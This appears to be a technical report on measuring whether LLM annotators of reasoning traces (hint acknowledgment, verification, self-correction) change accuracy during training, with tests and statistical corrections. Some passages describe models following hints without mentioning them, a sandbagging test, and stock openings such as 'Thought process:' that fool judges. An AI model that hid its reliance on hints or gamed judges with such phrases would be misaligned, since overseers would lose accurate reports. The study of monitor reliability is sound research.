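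The hints pointed to wrong answers. One prompt said that a Stanford professor favored option B, another showed what looked like leaked grading code, and a third said that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. The reference label comes from comparing the model's answers with and without the hint to see how much the hint changed its behavior, so the label does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the trace.

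The score is roughly the reader's recall multiplied by its specificity. Recall needs an adjustment because the model sometimes gives the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it gives that answer in 10% of responses without the hint and in 50% with it. The hint then accounts for 40 of the 50 points, or 80%. If the reader detects an influence in 60% of the responses with the hinted answer, its estimated recall is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The estimate cannot exceed 1. For specificity, the score uses the geometric mean of the reader's specificity on responses to prompts without the hint and its specificity on responses where the prompt included the hint but the model answered differently.

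| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These gains are averages over the two models on a subset of the tests. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they compare the starting model with the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps. The best of several noisy measurements will usually exceed the first even if nothing has changed. The later gains are measured from that early peak, which makes them look smaller.

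### A silent trace or a misreading

This score can rise even if the reader gets no better at recognizing the same behavior. The reference label records whether the hint changed the answer, while the reader sees only the text. If a model follows the hint without mentioning it, the trace contains no evidence of the influence. The reader's instructions also specified that the model should mention the hint explicitly, so "no" is the correct label for what the model wrote, but the score counts it as a miss.

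Training could therefore have raised the score by making the models mention hints more often, by making their mentions easier to recognize, or by reducing the reader's false alarms. Only the last two are changes in annotation error as this report defines it. To separate them from the first, researchers would need to compare the reader's labels with human labels of which traces mention the hint.

Xiong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, having also scored the models with a second reader. The two sets of scores were correlated on all five tests, with correlations ranging from 0.62 on code to 0.98 on medical questions. This suggests that the changes came from the models' text rather than from a quirk of one reader. But both readers are Qwen models and may misread the same passages. Shared errors are also a wider problem among judges. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine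 leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

In another test, which did not use the reader, the team changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning trace and checked whether the model's final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints whose answers followed the edited reasoning more closely also tended to get higher scores from the reader, so some of that model's gain probably reflects a real change in how it used its reasoning. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

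The text may also have become easier to read. On most tests, scores were higher at checkpoints where the model's word choice was more predictable. For the smaller model on medical questions, the correlation between unpredictability and score was about −0.82. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training narrowed the models' reasoning to fewer patterns, which are easier to monitor, but a correlation across checkpoints can't establish this because many things change together during training. If verification or backtracking also became easier to recognize, an annotator's recall would rise during training and make the behavior appear more common.

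### What the combined score leaves out

The study reports only the combined score, which is the product of recall and specificity. Those two rates could therefore change enough to distort a training curve without changing the score. Recall of 0.5 with specificity of 0.9 gives 0.45, and so does recall of 0.9 with specificity of 0.5. If 20% of traces contained the behavior and an annotator moved from the first pair to the second, the apparent rate would rise from 18% to 58%.

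The set of problems being scored can also change, because a problem drops out at any checkpoint where the hint doesn't make the hinted answer more common. If training taught a model to ignore hints on easy problems, the later scores would come mainly from hard ones, where the study found lower scores. Plotting only the problems that count at every checkpoint would avoid this but leave fewer problems.

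Still, the results suggest that error rates can change, and not always in the same direction. Training Qwen3-4B on science problems alone lowered its scores on the code tests and on a test of deliberate underperformance, while adding instruction-following data generally raised scores. False positives became more common with stronger solvers in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but less common after training in the OLMo-3 audit. A correction measured on one run may therefore be wrong for another, even if both use the same annotator and prompt.

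### Wording, language and length

Comparisons between models cannot show which feature of the text caused the errors, because models differ in many ways. A cleaner test keeps the content the same and changes only its form. *Checking the Checkers* describes several such tests on the programs and models that grade answers.

Notation alone can greatly affect recall. When researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four configurations of common answer-checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on the kinds of answer it was supposed to handle. If training changes how a model formats its answers, a program like this could show a false change in accuracy.

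Stock phrases can also raise the false-positive rate of a language model used as a judge. Single symbols and generic openings such as "Thought process:", submitted in place of real answers, raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rates were much lower for GPT-4o (14.6%) and OpenAI's o1 (6.0%), but larger judges did not consistently have lower rates. An annotator looking for verification might make similar errors on stock phrases that spread during reinforcement learning, though a response with only a generic opening is a more extreme case than a full trace.

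The most relevant result comes from a model trained with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. When researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing preserved the reasoning, that share of the gain came from wording that the reward model scored higher. Training directly rewarded such wording, so an annotator used only for measurement should be affected less. Researchers can apply the same test to an annotator by rephrasing traces from early and late checkpoints and labeling them again.

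The evidence on language is less specific. Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker rejected, 38.5% were correct, and the most common reasons for these wrong rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. Language can therefore contribute to misses, but this result doesn't isolate its effect, and the checker was not a language model. Translating the same traces and comparing the labels would separate the effect of language from the effect of the model that wrote the traces.

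The effect of length is also hard to isolate. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics with response limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. As the limit rose, the reader's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.34 and then 0.29. The largest drop was on code, from 0.47 to 0.30, while the score on general questions fell only from 0.27 to 0.26. They suggest that longer responses encourage redundant reasoning that is harder to monitor. But the limit applied during training, so it may have changed how the models reasoned and whether they mentioned the hint, as well as how much text the reader had to search. The result also seems to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that longer traces were more useful to weaker models, although helping a model finish a problem is a different task from finding one remark in a long trace. To isolate the effect of length, researchers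 could place the same passage in traces of different lengths and measure how often the annotator finds it.

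## Tests that reveal whether the annotator's errors have shifted

Error rates measured on other models can't show how an annotator performed on the traces used to make a particular graph, so researchers have to test it on those traces. They can compare its labels with human ones, rewrite traces without changing the behavior, add cases with known answers, check tool logs, or compare several annotators.

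### Human labels at several checkpoints

The most direct test is to have people label a sample of traces from at least the first and last checkpoints, then use their labels to calculate the annotator's recall and false-positive rate at each. The labelers should see the traces in random order, without step numbers or the annotator's labels, because someone who expects more checking late in training may find more of it. This reduces the bias but may not remove it, because the style of a trace can still reveal its checkpoint.

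Detecting a shift in the annotator's errors requires labels from more than one checkpoint. Some monitoring tools repeatedly run a judge on one fixed set of labeled outputs. Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that this can reveal a change in the judge, such as an update by its provider, but not errors that a new model's outputs cause, because the fixed set contains none of those outputs.

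The number of traces needed depends on the size of the shift. To detect a change in recall from s₁ to s₂, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

traces that really contain the behavior. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the study would detect a shift of this size four times in five. For recall of 0.90 and 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or about 97. The same formula works for false-positive rates, using traces that lack the behavior.

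| Shift to detect | Traces needed per checkpoint | Random traces needed if 10% contain the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.90 → 0.60 | 30 with the behavior | 300 |
| Recall 0.90 → 0.75 | 100 with the behavior | 1,000 |
| Recall 0.90 → 0.85 | 680 with the behavior | 6,800 |
| False-positive rate 0.02 → 0.10 | 135 without the behavior | 150 |

The last row is encouraging, because false alarms cause the most error when a behavior is rare, and 150 random traces per checkpoint would usually be enough to detect the shift that caused the false rise in the earlier example. Detecting small changes in recall takes much more labeling. A test that finds no significant change also doesn't show that recall stayed constant. If the annotator finds 90 of 100 real cases at both checkpoints, the 95% interval for the change in recall still runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points.

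Researchers should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping when the result looks decisive makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits and recalculated a 95% interval after every trace, up to 3,000 traces. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. They also give a method that allows repeated checks but produces wider intervals.

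### Sampling by the annotator's label

Reading random traces is wasteful when the annotator labels few of them positive. Researchers can instead sample separately from the annotator's positives and negatives, then weight each sampled trace by the number of traces it represents. The table applies this method to the earlier example of a hidden rise, where the true rate went from 20% to 30% while recall dropped from 0.90 to 0.60. Each checkpoint has 10,000 traces, and people read 200 positives and 200 negatives from each.

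| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's positives / negatives | 1,960 / 8,040 | 1,940 / 8,060 |
| Real cases among 200 positives | 184 | 186 |
| Real cases among 200 negatives | 5 | 30 |
| Recall without weights | 97% | 86% |
| Recall with weights | 90% | 60% |

At the late checkpoint, each sampled positive represents 9.7 traces and each sampled negative represents 40.3. The estimated number of real cases is therefore 186 × 9.7 ≈ 1,804 among the positives and 30 × 40.3 ≈ 1,209 among the negatives, which gives recall of 60%. Most of the drop would be hidden without the weights, and a check of the positives alone, like the precision check described earlier, would miss it entirely.

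Reading extra positives makes the false-positive rate more precise, but the estimate of recall depends mainly on the negatives. At the early checkpoint, it is based on only five missed cases. If the readers had happened to find two, the estimate would have been 96%, and if they had found eight, it would have been 85%. To find more misses, researchers can read more of the negatives that a keyword list or a second annotator flags. According to Ameur and colleagues, doing this safely requires that every trace have a known chance of selection, never below a fixed minimum, and be weighted by one divided by that chance. Researchers can later use the same labels to adjust the curve.

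### Separating the text from the problems

Recall can fall because the model's writing has changed or because more of the real cases now come from hard problems. Either can distort the curve, but a new annotator prompt is more likely to help with the first cause. If every checkpoint attempted the same problems, researchers can separate the two causes by comparing an early checkpoint with a late one. They take the problems on which both traces contain the behavior, and count those where the annotator found it in only one. If it found the behavior only in the early trace 20 times and only in the late trace 6 times, a McNemar test of whether chance could explain the split gives p ≈ 0.009.

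Li used a broader version to compare 35 coding agents. The test shuffles the agents' names among attempts that share a task and a reference label, recalculates the differences between agents, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real differences exceed nearly all the shuffled ones, the judge's errors depend on the agent and not only on the task. This was true of all three judges in Li's main analysis. The same calculation works with checkpoints in place of agents.

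A failed test can also point to a specific problem with the annotator. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrated a judge on code written by GPT-4o, then tested whether the calibration held for four other setups: GPT-4o with two different prompts, GPT-4o-mini, and one that produced deliberately buggy code. The calibration failed for two of them, including GPT-4o-mini, which was also the model used as the judge. This is a reason to be wary of using an annotator closely related to the model in training.

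### Rewriting traces in another style

Human labels can show that recall fell, but not why. To test whether wording is responsible, researchers can have a language model rewrite an early trace in the style of a late checkpoint, then run the annotator on both versions. Both contain the same behavior, so the correct label is the same. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by translating a mixed-language late trace into English or shortening a long one.

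*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to rewrite text by changing only word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, while preserving all facts, numbers, arguments and conclusions. For behavior labels, the prompt should also preserve every check, correction and abandoned attempt. The paper's prompt for lengthening text would be risky here because it asks for redundant phrasing and examples that restate existing points, and a restated result can look like verification. *BabelJudge* (2026) lengthens responses by repeating sentences they already contain, which needs no rewriting model and works in any language. But repeating a sentence that contains a check changes the number of checks, even if a yes-or-no label stays the same.

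People then have to confirm that the behavior survived the rewriting. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators compared 320 research ideas with their rewritten versions and judged whether the scientific content was the same. Readers of training traces would need to look specifically for checks that the rewriting had added or removed.

Researchers should count lost and gained labels separately, since they can cancel out. Suppose the annotator finds the behavior in 90 of 100 early traces that contain it. After the traces are rewritten, it misses 16 of those 90 and finds 2 of the 10 it had missed, so recall drops from 90% to 76%. Running the same test on traces that lack the behavior shows whether the new style also causes false alarms.

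Some labels change for other reasons, so the test needs a baseline. Running the annotator twice on unchanged traces measures its ordinary inconsistency, and rewriting early traces in their own style measures the effect of rewriting alone. All versions of the traces should go through the same server software. When *trajectory-judge* repeated an experiment on a newer version of its server software, the judge that saw only final replies changed 111 of its 400 decisions.

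An annotator that labeled everything positive would pass the rewriting test, so the annotator also needs to be tested on edits that should change its label. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore combines reformatting and paraphrasing, which should not change a judgment, with edits that should reverse it. When the label is for verification, such an edit could replace a recalculation with a bare statement that the result is correct.

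The test's main limitation is that the rewritten trace only imitates the late style. If many labels change, the annotator is sensitive to that style, but real late traces may have more or less of it. If few labels change, the annotator's labels could still depend on a feature that the rewriting didn't reproduce. The test also can't settle the earlier question of whether silent checking counts as verification.

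### Planting known cases

Researchers can also take traces without the behavior from each checkpoint and make two edited copies of each trace, one that adds the behavior and one that adds only its wording. For verification, the first copy might gain a passage that substitutes the answer back into the equation and compares the two sides. The second would gain a passage of similar length in the same place that reads "Let me double-check that" and then repeats the answer. The annotator should label the first copy positive and the second negative.

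Planting the same passage in every checkpoint's output tests whether the surrounding text makes it harder for the annotator to recognize. Writing the passage in each checkpoint's own style also tests whether the wording does. For tool use, the rest of the run must be consistent with the edit. *trajectory-judge* changed one call in a scripted customer-service run and then reran the whole script so that every later output matched the change.

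The matched negative copies matter because recall on planted cases can be misleading on its own. *trajectory-judge* gave one judge only the customer's request and the final reply, and planted four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. The judge could not detect these faults, but it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the fault type, and it flagged the same runs just as often without the fault. A smaller judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, so it had 99% recall but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. Subtracting the flag rate on the unedited runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones removes this effect. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses the same measure for agents that work with medical records. For a behavior curve, the equivalent is the share of real checks labeled positive minus the share of empty checks labeled positive, calculated separately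 at every checkpoint.

Planted cases can be much easier to recognize than natural ones. The judge in *trajectory-judge* that read every step flagged 44 of 50 planted runs in which the agent stopped too early, but only 6 of the 13 runs with this fault when a language model ran the agent. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution, which the planted faults never included. Detection also depended on wording. Among planted replies containing an invented promise, the judge caught one sentence in all 8 attempts and three other sentences in only 1 of 42 attempts combined. Researchers therefore need many different passages, preferably based on real ones from the same run. They should also treat the results as evidence of change between checkpoints, not as estimates of recall on natural cases.

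Traces that lack the behavior may also be unusual. If 90% of late traces contain verification, the remaining 10% may come mainly from easy problems or failed attempts, and an annotator could be more or less accurate on them than on typical late traces.

### Checking labels against tool logs

When a behavior leaves a record, a program can supply reference labels for every trace instead of a sample. To find self-correction in code, it can search for a call that returned an error, followed by a call with changed code that ran successfully. The share of these traces that the annotator labels as self-correction is its recall on logged repairs. If the program finds 400 such traces at step 50 and 600 at step 250, and the annotator labels 360 and 420 of them positive, its recall has fallen from 90% to 70%. The annotator's count would show 17% growth, although the real number of these repairs grew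 by 50%.

Logs can reveal false alarms as well, since a label of self-correction is wrong if no call in the trace returned an error.

The program can also make mistakes. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* caught every planted fault of four types but none of the other two types, which its eight rules didn't cover. A rule added later, which required the tools to be used in a set order, caught all 50 faults of one missing type and flagged none of the 100 clean scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules. A rule can also become less accurate during training. A program that detects repairs by looking for changes to the same file would miss them if the model began saving corrected code under a new name. People should therefore check a sample of the program's labels at each checkpoint.

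The annotator's recall on logged repairs is a useful but limited test of the rest of the curve. If it drops, the annotator is probably missing other cases too, but even if it holds steady, the annotator could still be missing more of the checks that the model writes in prose.

### Comparing several annotators

Running two or three annotators on the same traces is cheap and doesn't require anyone to read them. Researchers can plot each annotator's results against training step and see whether the disagreement between annotators changes.

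The gap between two annotators' apparent rates can change even when their error rates stay constant. Suppose one annotator has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and the other has 0.65 and 0.05. When the true rate is 10%, their apparent rates are 10.8% and 11.0%. When it is 40%, they are 37.2% and 29.0%. A better check is to plot one annotator's apparent rates against the other's, with one point per checkpoint. If error rates are constant, both apparent rates are linear functions of the true rate, so the points should lie on a straight line apart from sampling noise. If the points bend away from the line, or one apparent rate rises while the other falls, then either at least one annotator's error rates have changed or the two are measuring different things.

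*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), took the 10,276 traces in which a model had switched to the hinted answer and used three classifiers to label whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first was a list of 38 text patterns. The second used the same list and passed unmatched traces to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4.

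| Traces | Text patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (ranked 1st) | 68.3% (ranked 7th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (ranked 9th) | 81.0% (ranked 3rd) |

The panel's rate ranged from 9.1 points below Sonnet's for OLMo-3.1-32B to 30.6 points above it for Qwen3.5-27B. If these two models had been successive checkpoints, with OLMo first, the panel's curve would have risen by 27 points and Sonnet's would have fallen by about 13. Young had no human labels, so the data can't show which classifier was closer to the truth.

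The classifiers also partly measured different things. In one typical trace, the model mentions that a professor suggested answer B, analyzes the chemistry, and concludes that this also leads to B. The text patterns count the mention as an acknowledgment. Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and it labeled such traces negative because the model appeared to have worked out the answer independently. Among 2,034 traces with hints meant to elicit sycophancy, only the patterns and panel labeled 883 positive, and only Sonnet labeled 2 positive. Random mistakes would not be so one-sided. Young considers both definitions defensible.

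Annotators that use different definitions could produce diverging curves even if none of them made errors. If training taught a model to mention hints and then reason independently, a classifier that detects mentions would show a rise, while one that detects reliance on the hint would show a fall. Researchers should therefore give every annotator the same definition and examples, then read some of the disagreements from each checkpoint to see whether they come from errors or different interpretations.

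Annotators can disagree about how common a behavior is and still agree about how much it changed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) used four language models as annotators to measure how often simulated users agreed with a mental health chatbot. Their baseline rates ranged from 8.5% to 22.2%. When the chatbot began choosing replies that were likely to win agreement, every annotator recorded an increase of between 7.3 and 9.2 percentage points, so it is unlikely that one annotator's quirks produced the increase. However, the team measured how well the annotators agreed on individual messages only in baseline conversations, so that check could not show whether the new replies affected their labels.

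### Errors that annotators share

Agreement between annotators is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a unanimous verdict from ten judges carries as much information as 3.5 independent verdicts. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

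Annotators' shared errors can also shift in the same direction. Li examined 15 automatic evaluators of web agents whose attempts experts had also graded. All 15 accepted failed attempts by the strongest of the four agents more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by between 0.3 and 11.9 points. Some of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but all were in the same direction. If a training run had the same effect, every annotator's curve would be biased upward, and their agreement would seem to confirm the trend.

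The same problem limits a method that estimates error rates without any reference labels. As Ameur and colleagues explain, if annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known, two annotators' labels are correlated only because both respond to the real behavior. The covariance of annotators 1 and 2 is then π(1 − π)J₁J₂, where π is again the true rate and J is Youden's J. Three annotators give three such equations, and with a fourth equation from all three together, we can solve for π and the three values of J at each checkpoint. But if a phrase like "let me double-check" misleads all three annotators, the method treats their shared mistake as evidence of real behavior, so an increase in the phrase would look like an increase in checking.

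### When human labels also get worse

People may struggle with late traces too, especially long, terse or multilingual ones. Li cites a finding by Wen and colleagues that training with human feedback can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong outputs. That risk is probably greatest when human approval is the reward, but a model trained only on correct answers could also learn to write in ways that mislead readers.

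Even a few errors by human readers can look like a large change in the annotator. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain the behavior, and the annotator has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If readers wrongly mark 3% of the other 900 traces as positive, they add 27 false cases. The annotator will correctly label nearly all of these negative, and each of those labels will count as a miss. Its measured recall drops to about 71%, although its real recall is still 90%. If the annotator also marks those 27 traces positive, its measured recall is 92%, and the comparison counts the 27 false positives as correct.

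Double labeling, in which two people label each sampled trace independently, can reveal some of these problems if researchers report agreement at every checkpoint. In the web-agent data that Li used, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 traces that both had labeled. This single figure helps judge the labels overall, but it can't show whether agreement was lower for some agents than for others. If agreement in a training study fell from 95% on early traces to 75% on late ones, part of any apparent change in the annotator may have come from the people labeling the traces.

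Agreement among humans is also a standard for judging the annotator. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, take three human labels for each item, replace one with a language model's label, and test whether agreement falls by more than a set amount. About 100 items are often enough. If human agreement falls across checkpoints but replacing a label makes little difference at any of them, the behavior has probably become harder for both humans and the annotator to identify.

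For this purpose, the test needs a fixed allowance. By default, the allowance is a tenth of the disagreement among people. If human agreement fell from 0.8 to 0.4 on their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the allowance would triple from 0.02 to 0.06, making the test easier to pass on late traces. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because random labels began to pass when agreement was below 0.1. They acknowledge that no test based on human labels can rule out a bias that people and the model share.

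Readers should also have an "undecidable" option, and researchers should report how often readers choose it at each checkpoint. Li excluded the web-agent traces that experts had marked as unsure, which is reasonable if such traces are equally common in every group. But if readers can't decide on 3 of 100 early traces and 25 of 100 late ones, excluding them leaves the clearest late traces, on which the annotator probably does well. The annotator's recall could appear stable even though it had fallen. Giving readers more information than the annotator has, such as a worked solution, the full tool log or a translation, should reduce the number of undecidable traces.

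Planted cases can test the human readers as well as the annotator. Researchers can mix some into the traces that readers label, without telling them which ones are planted, and calculate the readers' recall and false-positive rate at each checkpoint. If readers recognize 95% of planted checks in early traces and 75% in late ones, their labels can't establish how the annotator's recall changed. The researchers may then need a simpler definition that readers can still apply to the late traces, or may have to end the curve at the last checkpoint where the readers were reliable.

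## Correcting a trend with labeled samples

Researchers can use reference labels to correct a trend as well as to check the annotator. One method measures the annotator's error rates and corrects for them. Another estimates the share of positives from the reference labels and uses the annotator's labels only to make that estimate more precise. With the first method, researchers can reuse one labeled sample across many checkpoints, which saves a lot of work but can leave a false trend in place.

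### Reversing the annotator's errors

Solving p = f + Jπ for the true rate gives

π = (p − f)/(s − f).

Subtracting f removes the intercept, and dividing by J = s − f undoes the shrinkage. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. However, *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) credits the formula to a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass.

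In the earlier example of a false rise, the apparent rate went from 10.8% to 18.0% only because the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 10%. Suppose researchers measured the error rates only at the early checkpoint and used them to correct both. The early estimate is (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88, or 10%, which is correct. The late estimate is (0.18 − 0.02)/0.88, or 18.2%, so the correction increases the false rise from 7.2 points to 8.2. Using the late checkpoint's own error rates gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80, which is the true 10%.

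Using the same error rates at both checkpoints always has this effect. The f terms cancel, so the corrected change is Δp/J. The correction stretches the plotted trend by a constant factor and cannot change its direction. Fiedler derives the resulting error, which in this report's notation is

[πΔs + (1 − π)Δf]/J,

where π is the late checkpoint's true rate, J is the early checkpoint's, and Δ again means late minus early. In the hidden rise, where recall fell from 0.90 to 0.60 while the true rate rose to 30%, the error is 0.3 × (−0.30)/0.88, or −10.2 points. The correction would give 19.8% at the late checkpoint instead of 30%.

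Even with the right error rates, the estimate can be imprecise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J².

n is the number of traces that only the annotator labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of reference-labeled traces without and with the behavior. The three terms come from sampling error in p, f and s. Dividing by J scales each error by 1/J, so the variance grows as 1/J². A one-point error in p becomes 1.25 points when J is 0.80 and 5 points when J is 0.20. The estimate can be negative if the measured f exceeds p.

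The fraction of reference labels that are positive is also an estimate of the true rate. The same paper works out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this one. If recall equals specificity and annotator labels are unlimited, J has to be above about 0.71 even in the best case, where half the traces contain the behavior. At a J of 0.80, the corrected estimate is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' responses, was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

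### Starting from the reference labels

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined a method called prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of reference labels with a large set of model predictions. For one checkpoint it works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of the checkpoint's traces, which gives the mean reference label, ȳ.
2. The annotator labels the same sample, which gives its apparent rate there.
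3. The annotator labels the remaining traces, which gives its apparent rate on those.
4. The estimate is ȳ + λ(apparent rate on the rest − apparent rate on the sample).

Suppose people find the behavior in 11% of 1,000 traces sampled from the late checkpoint of the false rise. The annotator flags 19.5% of this sample but only 18.0% of 10,000 other traces from that checkpoint. The sample therefore probably has a slightly higher share of real cases than the checkpoint as a whole, and the estimate should be lowered. With λ at 0.44, the corrected estimate is 11 + 0.44 × (18.0 − 19.5), or 10.3%.

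The weight λ sets how much the annotator's labels count. At 0 the estimate is the mean reference label, and at 1 it is the original prediction-powered inference estimate. If the sample is random, any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the annotator's expected rate is the same on both sets of traces. When the annotator has labeled many more traces than people have, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is close to π(1 − π)J/[p(1 − p)]. Researchers estimate this value from the data.

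In that formula, λ approaches zero as J does, so PPI++ degrades gradually. Its estimate comes to rely on the reference labels alone instead of dividing by a tiny number. The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points, when the true rate is 10%, people have labeled 1,000 random traces, and only the annotator has labeled another 10,000.

| Annotator | J | Reference labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
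|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.90, f = 0.02 | 0.88 | ±1.9 | ±1.3 | ±1.1 |
| s = 0.90, f = 0.10 | 0.80 | ±1.9 | ±2.5 | ±1.5 |
| s = 0.60, f = 0.40 | 0.20 | ±1.9 | ±15.9 | ±1.8 |

With the worst annotator, PPI++ is almost no better than using the reference labels alone, and Rogan-Gladen is nearly useless. The planning formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

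*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this ranking holds generally for yes-or-no labels when the reference sample is random. In large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be, the original form (λ = 1) is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is less precise still. In simulations with 2,000 items, 1% to 10% of them labeled by people, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of the original form. Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when recall and specificity were both 0.6.

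The team also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using two judges and 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 with Rogan-Gladen. The human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24–26 points by the usual formula for a proportion, so the judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, added little information.

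### Why PPI++ needs labels from every checkpoint

PPI++ starts from the share of real cases in one checkpoint's traces, so labels from step 50 give an estimate for step 50. Suppose researchers keep those labels but use the apparent rate from step 250. If the annotator's error rates have stayed constant, the apparent rate has changed by J times the true change, so λ must be 1/J to recover the true change. Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this λ is algebraically identical to Rogan-Gladen. For the false rise, it gives 10 + (18.0 − 10.8)/0.88, which is 18.2% again. PPI++ also stops being stable at low J, because 1/J grows as J shrinks.

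If each checkpoint has its own labeled sample, PPI++ does not need the annotator's error rates to stay constant across checkpoints. If recall drops at step 250, the annotator misses more cases in both the labeled sample and the unlabeled outputs, so the sample still reflects the annotator's errors on the rest. A less accurate annotator only makes the estimate less precise.

### A test with known answers

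Fiedler compared these corrections in simulations and on real data. Both involved two models, which can stand in for two checkpoints.

The two simulated models differed by 5 points in true accuracy, and the judge's recall equaled its specificity for each. In one set of simulations, Fiedler kept the judge's J 0.05 higher for the second model and varied the overall level of J. The intervals from Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates missed the true gap too often even at moderate J, and the method did worse as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. The shared correction's bias grew with the difference in J. At a difference of 0.3, the correction was more biased than the raw labels, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with labels from both models was comparatively stable in both sets. Using each model's own error rates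 in the Rogan-Gladen formula removed much of the bias but left the estimates imprecise.

The real data are the MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B discussed earlier. Qwen stands in for the early checkpoint, for which labels already exist, and Gemma for the late one. The shared correction estimated error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models. PPI++ used both models' answers to half as many questions, so it needed the same number of labels. Rogan-Gladen with separate error rates for each model needed twice as many labels. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

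| | Biology | Math | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| J for Gemma / Qwen | 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.34 / 0.45 |
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Raw labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | +9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) |
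| PPI++ | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33, and the interval is entirely negative even though the true difference is positive. Using separate error rates removed this confident error, but the interval covers more than 100 points. PPI++ found the right direction but overstated the difference, and its interval narrowly excludes the true value. Because Gemma's J is 0.09, its λ is only about 0.05, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the labeled questions. Gemma probably happened to do better on those, relative to Qwen, than on the rest. Doubling the labels gave a similar estimate of 14.2 points.

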